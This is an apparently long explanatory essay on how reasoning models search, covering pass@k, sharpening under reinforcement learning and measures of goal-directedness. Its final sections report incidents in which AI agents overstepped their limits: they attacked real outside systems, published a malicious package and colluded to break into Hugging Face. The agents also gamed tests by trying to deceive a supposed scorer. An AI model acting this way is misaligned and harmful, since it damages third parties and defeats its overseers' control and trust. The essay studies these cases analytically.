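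Visual perception is the clearest weak spot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, November 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with questions about text. The likely reason is that a chain of thought works from what the model has already extracted from an image, so if the model has misjudged which of two lines is longer, thousands of further tokens build on the same misjudgement.

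When Kelly and colleagues also required models to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the average for the top five fell to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten independent tries, but it will get all ten right only 74% of the time. An agent that has to read a hundred screens in a row needs every reading to be right, and sampling more answers helps with that only if there is a way to identify the correct one.

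## How the search inside the context compares with the training behind it

When a reasoning model solves a problem in 10,000 tokens, part of the work happens during the run and the rest was done in training. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to continue ordinary text, and reinforcement learning then turns the base model into a reasoning model. If the base model could already solve the same problems occasionally, a long chain of thought may only be a more reliable way to reach answers that pretraining made possible.

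### Many attempts by the base model

Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts and comparing their pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they usually make a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that include a correct attempt. If one attempt in ten is correct and k is 5, then 126 of the 252 possible choices miss it, so pass@5 is 50%.

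Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The further-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The same happened on programming and visual problems, where the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions.

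The results for one 7-billion-parameter model show the two measures moving apart during training:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

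Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. With 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to 0.05% on the other, average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 56%.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind the rarest successes. After they removed AIME problems that were easy to guess, the base model had solved seven of the hardest ones. It had at least one valid chain for five of these, and one more was too unclear to judge. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

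Yue et al. (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. But a small model trained to imitate R1's chains of thought did better than its base model however many attempts both were given, because it could learn from a stronger model.

If a base model succeeds once in 256 attempts, a checker still has to pick out the correct one. A reasoning model that gets the same answer in one run doesn't need the checker. But by the earlier formula, choosing the best of 256 attempts supplies at most about 6.6 bits of selection, so the reasoning model can replace that selection without a powerful search.

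### Sharpening and discovery

Researchers call the effect Yue and colleagues described "sharpening". Liu and colleagues defended the opposite view in their 2025 work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), arguing that longer training on more varied tasks leads to solutions the base model almost never samples.

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, think that both sharpening and discovery can happen. They expect sharpening when training uses short chains (under about 8,000 tokens), a narrow set of problems and a reward of 0 or 1, because the easiest way to earn more reward is then to repeat whatever has already worked. Discovery becomes possible when the model can combine skills it already has, such as proposing a solution, checking it and revising it. Longer chains of these steps succeed more often, so training reinforces them.

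For example, suppose a base model checks and revises a finished attempt 30% of the time. It will complete ten such rounds in a row about 6 times in a million. If training raises the 30% to 90%, it will do so about 35% of the time. The base model could do every step, but 256 samples from it would almost certainly not include the whole chain. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a question of definition, but it makes a large practical difference to search within the context.

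Work from 2026 supports parts of both positions. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with eight rollouts per problem. If even one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances of solving other problems. On two benchmarks, three-quarters of the training raised average accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

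Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number became unsolvable. A few of the apparent discoveries may be luck, since a model with a 0.3% success rate has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a more convincing experiment, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct rollouts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal on such problems, but this version gave every wrong answer a negative score, which pushed the model away from approaches that had failed.

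They then developed a method that concentrates on these problems. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. If the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. But 32 attempts is a weak test of whether a model has learned to solve new problems, since the base models in the 2025 study sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to match the models trained with reinforcement learning.

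In the largest experiment, Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy with one attempt kept climbing. They describe this as a period of discovery followed by a longer period of sharpening. Some of the early rise may have come from the model learning to finish its answers properly, which base models often fail to do.

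Tang and colleagues nevertheless call pretraining a rigid upper bound and write that reinforcement learning can't invent concepts missing from the pretraining data. They didn't test this by removing a concept from the data, so the question remains open, as does the one in Byrnes's linear algebra experiment.

The sharpening view still had support in November 2026, when *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* found that reinforcement learning changed a model's output probabilities but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to keep solutions that the base model already has, but says that adding new ones requires something more, such as a curriculum, search or tools. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems in a curriculum can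 extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

This evidence best supports the view that standard training mostly sharpens what the base model can already do, especially in its later stages, and that discovery is possible when training keeps rewarding progress on unsolved problems. The evidence is less informative about the hardest things reasoning models now do. If a long proof has 100 points at which the base model makes the right choice half of the time, finding the proof by sampling would take about 10³⁰ attempts. No pass@k experiment could show whether such a proof was "already in" the base model, and the phrase loses most of its meaning at that scale.

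### Better answers without training

If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a base model, a better way of sampling from that model should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* without any training, rewards or answer checking. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results to add up to 1, so an answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

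Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers differs from sharpening those of each token separately. Suppose one opening has a 40% probability and leads to a single answer, while another has 60% and leads to three answers with 20% each, and that sharpening raises probabilities to the fourth power. Sharpening the first choice favours the second opening, because 0.6⁴ is about five times 0.4⁴. Sharpening complete answers favours the first, because 0.4⁴ is more than five times 3 × 0.2⁴. The method therefore favours steps that lead to one likely answer over steps that lead to several less likely ones.

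Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated the result. Their program lets the model write 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and chooses between the two versions by comparing their probabilities. It tries ten such rewrites before moving on to the next 192 tokens.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
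|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Each token sharpened separately | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Complete answers sharpened | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpening each token separately, which takes no extra compute, accounts for most of the improvement. The full method needed about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so it is itself a way of using test-time compute.

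Scores also depend on the grading method. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave credit if any marked answer in the response was right, the same untrained model scored 64.5% on the same mathematics benchmark. Reinforcement learning may therefore raise scores on such tests partly by teaching the model how to present an answer.

The comparison covers only a mild form of reinforcement learning. The trained model's answers averaged 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model, and were far shorter than R1's chains of thought. Karan and Du showed that sampling can replace much of the training that produces somewhat better short solutions, but not that it can make a base model explore, backtrack and check its work for thousands of tokens.

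### Thirteen trained numbers

Another way to judge how much reinforcement learning adds is to limit how much it can change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all 7.6 billion weights of a Qwen model and trained only 13 new numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Each number controls the strength of a fixed adjustment to the weights, built from random patterns and the main directions of the model's weight matrices.

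Training these 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. The true gain could be much smaller, because the paper elsewhere reports 88.2% for the same untrained model. A broader set of six benchmarks is more informative. Training 13 numbers raised average accuracy on them from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. Training 196 numbers raised it to 53.2%, and training every weight raised it to 55.2%.

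Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, did much worse than reinforcement learning at this size. On the school problems, it reached 83% with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that in supervised training the model has to absorb every detail of a solution, including wording that doesn't matter, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning picks out only what affects success.

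Twenty-six bytes is exactly enough to store the sentence "Check each step as you go." An instruction that short can greatly improve someone's work only if they already know how to check a step. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer.

The result may not apply widely. All the tests were in mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. The Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiment started from a model already trained to follow instructions, and it wasn't designed to produce the very long reasoning chains that R1 does.

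### One bit per rollout

Reinforcement learning can get by with so few numbers partly because each rollout gives it very little information. The model wrote the text of the rollout itself, so the only news is whether the answer was right. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in that verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A rollout scored as right or wrong gives the training algorithm at most one bit of information, however long it is. It gives 1 bit on average when the chance of a correct answer is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10% and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. Morris and colleagues made four attempts at each of 7,500 school problems and did this three times, which gave 90,000 rollouts and at most 90,000 bits, but the 13 numbers they trained can store only 208 bits.

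R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were correct. That is about 0.7 megabytes, or one bit for every 127,000 of the model's weights. Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining, where the model learns from every token of text.

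A small amount of information can still have a large effect. One bit can determine whether a model stops at its first answer or checks it, and a few million bits can select among a huge number of procedures. But the limit makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning of this kind teaches a model much factual or conceptual knowledge. That knowledge has to come from pretraining, or from what the model reads and works out during a run.

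### Better weights or longer chains

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate at a given length of reasoning and let it benefit from much longer chains of reasoning. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, separated these effects by comparing Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an earlier model often called Sonnet 3.6.

Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's accuracy against the logarithm of the number of tokens and drew a straight line through the points. The line's height at Sonnet 3.6's usual length shows how accurate Sonnet 3.7 would be without longer chains of thought. Ord credited the difference between that height and Sonnet 3.6's accuracy to better weights, and the rest of the improvement to longer chains.

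| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as Sonnet 3.6's answers, so most of the improvement came from work the model did during the run.

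Sonnet 3.6 might not have gained 28 points by writing 30 times as much. A full comparison would need four results (each model with short and with long chains), and the one for Sonnet 3.6 with long chains is missing. If longer chains alone would have gained Sonnet 3.6 only 3 points, the other 25 would come from training and length together, and any split between the two would be arbitrary. Ord's figures establish at most that training did little for accuracy at the old length.

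The figures are also uncertain. Ord had to assume that Sonnet 3.7 was built from Sonnet 3.6, and his data include no confirmation of this from Anthropic. A straight line may fit poorly near the extremes because it can't continue beyond 100%. The comparison covers only one pair of models, from the beginning of the reasoning era.

*Ring-Zero* gives more recent evidence on the effect of length alone, because one set of weights can run at three levels of effort. On the 2026 AIME, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 90.8% when the average chain grew from 2,353 to 8,085 tokens, but only to 91.4% when it grew to 20,817. During training, Tang and colleagues also saw chains grow longer on easy problems that the model already solved on the first attempt, so some of the extra length was padding.

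Ord also compared the two kinds of scaling in OpenAI's published charts. Using 100 times as much test-time compute raised o1's accuracy on the AIME from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, the same 60-point gain would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. So tripling the length of a chain raises accuracy about as much as using ten times the reinforcement learning.

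He inferred in November 2025 that cheap gains from scaling up reinforcement learning were nearly over. Models have improved a lot since then, but developers changed pretraining, reinforcement learning and the surrounding software at the same time, so we can't tell from this progress whether he was right about reinforcement learning. AISI's finding that newer models benefit more from large token budgets suggests that better training and longer runs each increase the benefit of the other.

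### Inner steps for each outer step

Pope's argument against a sharp left turn relied on the inner learner being small. He contrasted language models with the human brain, which he estimated makes 1.2 billion updates for each step of genetic evolution. In a comparable count for a reasoning model, each token is an inner step and each weight update is an outer step.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each of R1-Zero's weight updates used 512 rollouts. DeepSeek published the average rollout length during training only as a curve, but R1's 8,793 tokens on competition problems can stand in for it. That gives about 4.5 million tokens per update (512 × 8,793). If every rollout had reached the final limit of 65,536 tokens, the total would have been 33.6 million.

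DeepSeek also generated the rollouts in groups of 8,192 and split each group across 16 updates, so the model generated about 72 million tokens before any of those updates affected its output.

Agents can work for much longer. If a developer trained an agent on runs of a million tokens and kept the same 512 rollouts per update, the count would be 512 million:

| | Inner steps in one run or life | Inner steps per outer step, all runs together |
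|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, estimated average length | 8,793 | 4.5 million |
| R1-Zero, maximum length | 65,536 | 33.6 million |
| Agent with million-token runs (assumed) | 1 million | 512 million |

Comparing the last figure with Pope's 1.2 billion is misleading, even though the two are within a factor of three, because Pope counted the updates in one brain and the 512 rollouts can't read one another's work. In a fair comparison, which uses a single run, R1-Zero is about 136,000 times below the human figure and the million-token agent is about 1,200 times below it.

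Even the corrected count depends on treating each token as one update. A token passes on at most about 17 bits of text, while an update to a brain or a network can change a vast number of connections. A chain of 8,793 tokens might have only a few dozen steps if we count the points where the model changes its approach, or about half a million if we count every layer of every forward pass in a 60-layer network. Since the choice of unit can change the ratio by a factor of 10,000, the ratio is no basis for predicting a sudden jump in ability.

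The amount of computation is easier to compare, and the balance has changed since Pope described it, because reinforcement learning makes the model's own runs part of training. Ord cites an xAI chart suggesting that by July 2025 the company was using about as much computation for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. Only part of that computation goes to the model's runs, since the training algorithm also has to calculate the weight changes, but the inner process no longer takes just a small share of the total.

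Each rollout also starts with everything pretraining has put into the weights, which for R1-Zero included a great deal of mathematics. A newborn brain has to learn language, objects and numbers during its life. R1-Zero could produce impressive results with far less learning within a run, so those results are weaker evidence of a powerful inner learner than they would be in a child.

Training also controls the inner process much more closely than evolution does. It scores every run and reinforces the tokens in successful ones, so a useful habit can pass directly into the weights, whereas evolution can't write what a brain has learned into its genes.

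Training on the reward preserves little of what the model works out in a run. Its partial results, failed approaches and understanding of the problem disappear with the context, and the weights get at most one bit from the reward. For R1-Zero, that is about one bit for every 8,793 tokens. For the million-token agent, it would be one bit per million tokens unless the developers also scored intermediate steps. This limit does not apply to notes and files that an agent keeps for later runs, because they carry text forward without passing through the reward.

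## Whether the search pursues a goal

How much a model can work out during a run is a separate question from what goal the work serves. A satnav compares thousands of routes and picks the fastest, but the driver chooses the destination. A reasoning model may likewise pursue a goal that someone else sets. It may also bring its own aims to the search, or it may only be continuing a pattern of text that looks like a search.

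### What counts as pursuing a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the standard terms for discussing concerns about inner optimizers. They called a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search.

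A chain of thought can visibly meet this definition. In the *Countdown* example, the model generated sums, compared them with its target of 99 and stopped when one matched. If the prompt had asked for 98, the model would have searched for 98 with the same weights. The 2019 paper focused mainly on objectives that a model acquires in training, which might differ from what its developers wanted. A model whose objective comes entirely from the prompt can count as a mesa-optimizer during one run and have no objective afterwards.

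Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different distinction in 2019, between selection and control. A selection process can generate many options, evaluate each one and discard the bad ones without consequence, as a program does when it scores a million designs. A control process can take only one course of action, as a guided missile can fly only one path. Solving a *Countdown* puzzle is selection, while sending an email is control, because the agent can't take the email back. Agents do both, since they compare imagined actions in their chains of thought and then carry one out. Skill at selection may not carry over to control if the imagined consequences are wrong or have little effect on the choice, as with the deep lookahead of the four-in-a-row players.

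Behavioural accounts rely on what a system does, not on its internal workings. The test is whether the system still reaches the same end when conditions change, often measured by comparing its actions with the best possible ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that failure can mislead under this approach, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. Success can mislead too, because a habit may produce the right action in familiar conditions. Psychologists separate habits from goals by changing the value of the outcome. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and still presses it just as fast after eating its fill, it is probably acting from habit.

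### Four tests and three claims

These definitions suggest tests that need no access to a model's weights. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the 9:15 train to Leeds so they can attend a noon meeting there.

| What changes | Goal-directed search | Shallow adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting moves to Manchester | Looks for trains to Manchester | Carries on with Leeds |
| The railway cancels the 9:15 | Finds another train that arrives before noon | Keeps trying to book the 9:15 |
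| The 9:15 now arrives at 12:30 | Books an earlier train or asks the user | Books the 9:15, as the request was worded |
| The agent does the task 20 times | The steps vary, but the user is nearly always on time | Success depends on accidents of wording and sampling |

No single row settles whether the search pursues a goal. A model trained on thousands of bookings could have learned all the right responses as habits. An agent that books the 9:15 anyway may be deferring to the user's instruction, which is also a kind of aim. The tests are most informative when used together and in situations unlike those in training.

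Even a model that passed all four would show less than people often infer, because discussions of goal-directed AI tend to merge three claims:

- The model searches within a task. It generates options and chooses among them by how well they serve the end it is working on.
- The model persists in a given task. It keeps working towards that end over many steps, despite obstacles, distractions or reasons to stop.
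- The model keeps aims across tasks. It brings the same end to unrelated tasks, whatever the prompts ask for.

A chess program searches very hard but does nothing to prolong the game or start another. The fear of a hidden optimizer with its own plans applies only if a model keeps its aims from one task to the next. Even without such aims, a model can do people a lot of harm by persisting in a task that somebody gave it.

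### How hard models try

A poor result may mean that a model can't do a task or that it doesn't use the abilities it has. To tell these apart, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first measured what each model could do on separate parts of a task. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result on the whole task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get by making full use of the abilities it had shown. If random choices build a tower 15 cm high on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model actually reaches 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

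In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two virtual blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. One reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by 0.9 cm, while an average of nine readings is off by about 0.3 cm, so repeated measurements help a model pick taller blocks. The researchers recorded each model's errors when it only had to estimate a height. They then simulated which blocks a model with those errors would choose.

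Most of the eight models performed below their ability. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, higher than any block could be. Models did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement they stayed far below their potential.

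Some models persisted better than others. In a harder task, the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to its messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but used nearly all of their ability. The models ranked roughly the same across four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking also largely matched how willing they were to rebuild a fallen tower.

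These results measure only search and persistence towards a goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model that takes too few measurements may be pursuing another goal, such as keeping its outputs short, a preference it picked up in training. They also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies, so the results are best read as a baseline from early 2025. GPT-6 Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 is much stronger evidence of goal pursuit, because the model had to work out what the goal was as well as how to reach it.

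Agents can also pursue a goal reliably in some respects but not in others. The agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* performed well when researchers transformed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals influenced its behaviour, as one would expect if the model responds partly to what helps it reach the goal and partly to what goals usually look like.

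### Errors without a common direction

If a model steadily pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to measure how consistently models fail. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. The following answers illustrate it for a question whose right answer is 10:

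| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula for probabilities. For programming, they compared which tests a model's code passed on each attempt.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared responses to the same question. Responses longer than the median were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

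This doesn't show that reasoning makes models erratic, because a confusing line of thought may cause a model both to write more and to give unpredictable answers. Raising the reasoning budget lowered incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also lowered it. With 32 answers, the variance drops to about 1/32 of its original size, while the bias stays the same.

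Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to fail less consistently, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even as performance improves. For example, if bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, the total error halves while incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer taking steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, then let them continue from their own outputs. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. These networks are the closest thing in the study to a mesa-optimizer, although they had an optimizer to copy.

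Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason they give is that almost none of the possible systems whose state changes from step to step optimize a single fixed objective. This rarity means such systems are unlikely to arise by chance, but training could still produce them. Programs that play good chess are just as rare, and training finds them because it rewards winning.

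The measurements are mainly evidence about persistence. A model whose long runs vary widely in outcome is not reliably steering towards anything. But it may still have an aim that it pursues badly, since an aim produces consistent errors only if the model is competent enough to fail in the same way each time. The study also provides little evidence about aims kept across tasks. Its questions had clear right answers, and the researchers thought the models' training objectives matched the intended ones. Where the two objectives differ, the researchers expect bias to make up most of the error as models improve.

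### Tasks pursued too far

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice machine. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. None of the prompts listed the systems the models were allowed to access. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

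In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When the company showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from that run one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated evidence as coming from real systems about 1% of the time.

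Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, with edited evidence. When there were stronger signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45%. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. That looks like goal-directed search, since the model kept pursuing the same goal after it gave up its first method.

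Another experiment suggests the opposite. The company inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise and counted how often the model stopped immediately.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next turn | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An instruction remains just as valid after three turns, so if the model had been weighing its options against stable goals and limits, the delay should have made little difference. The company suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started it. This is close to shallow adaptation, with the model's own recent work as the pattern it follows.

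The model's statements about harm also depended on its context. When questioned soon after committing to the plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects about 88% of the time. The figure fell to almost zero later in the run, then rose back to about 40% after the software compressed the context for the second time. The weights were the same throughout, so something in the context must have sustained the denial.

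In a different incident, an internal research model lost its practice machine to an automatic shutdown. The model spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it had found was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and attacked outside systems. It stopped after recognizing the name of a real company. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions offered an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but it might never stop if the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next.

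However, this model did quit in another set of replays, where the instructions allowed it to end the exercise without penalty if a technical failure had made success impossible. It quit within four turns of its machine disappearing every time. In a separate incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but a software fault prevented it. Some of the persistence in these runs therefore came from exercises that offered no way to quit.

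Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, whose name closely resembled that of the fictional target, but treated the company as part of the exercise. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in about 67% when given extra evidence that the company was real. When a notice on the system forbade access, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of what the model did was harmless reading. When the operator explicitly prohibited access, the rate fell to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended much more on whether it had permission than on whether the target was real.

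Four runs of this exercise made the same mistake about the same company, which is bias rather than variance in the terms of *The Hot Mess of AI*. But investigators found these runs by looking for failures, so they don't show how common the mistake was.

Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. The incidents are strong evidence of persistence, some of it ingenious and some mechanical, but not of goals that carry over between tasks. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do in a real system.

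### Agents in search of a passing score

An incident at OpenAI provides stronger evidence for a common aim. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test there broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

Two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because their instructions allowed only one way of obtaining a hidden answer, and that way could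 not work in an estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs.

Within hours, the agents had found another way to produce the answer to any of the tasks. But they assumed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail them for using the wrong method. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have earned full marks by submitting their answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the supposed scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

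The investigators had AI agents label the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
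| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive of about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records was that of about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. They had assigned them using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The exact numbers deserve little weight, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

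In their reasoning, the agents sometimes clearly judge an option by how well it serves a goal. One agent had prepared a risky experiment on the scorer. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin the agent's own result in more than 20%, and it cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its work. The agent was searching within a task and using the expected score to compare its options.

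Other agents followed what was going on around them. Over 90% of the 533 agents active during the main part of the attack joined it quickly. Many had no clear account of how it would help them, and some took up whatever work was under way without much deliberation. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. The agents had hundreds of messages about the attack in their contexts, so joining would have been the easiest pattern to follow, with or without a goal. The 90% figure is also weaker evidence of consistency than 90% of independent runs would be, because the agents were reading one another's messages.

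Agents given many different tasks all sought a passing score, even where this conflicted with their instructions, which bears on whether they keep the same aim across tasks. The prompts said that agents would fail if they used other methods, so success and failure were already in the context, but the prompts didn't ask for a pass by any available means. The most natural explanation, which outcome reward doesn't rule out, is that training rewarded success on a huge range of tasks and gave the agents a general disposition to seek whatever counts as success.

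Some agents also gave up their own chances to help the group by volunteering for experiments that could end their runs. One with a large remaining budget went ahead after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to zero. No task required this, but it may have come from the messages, which asked for volunteers and pressured those who hesitated, or from training, since one researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings.

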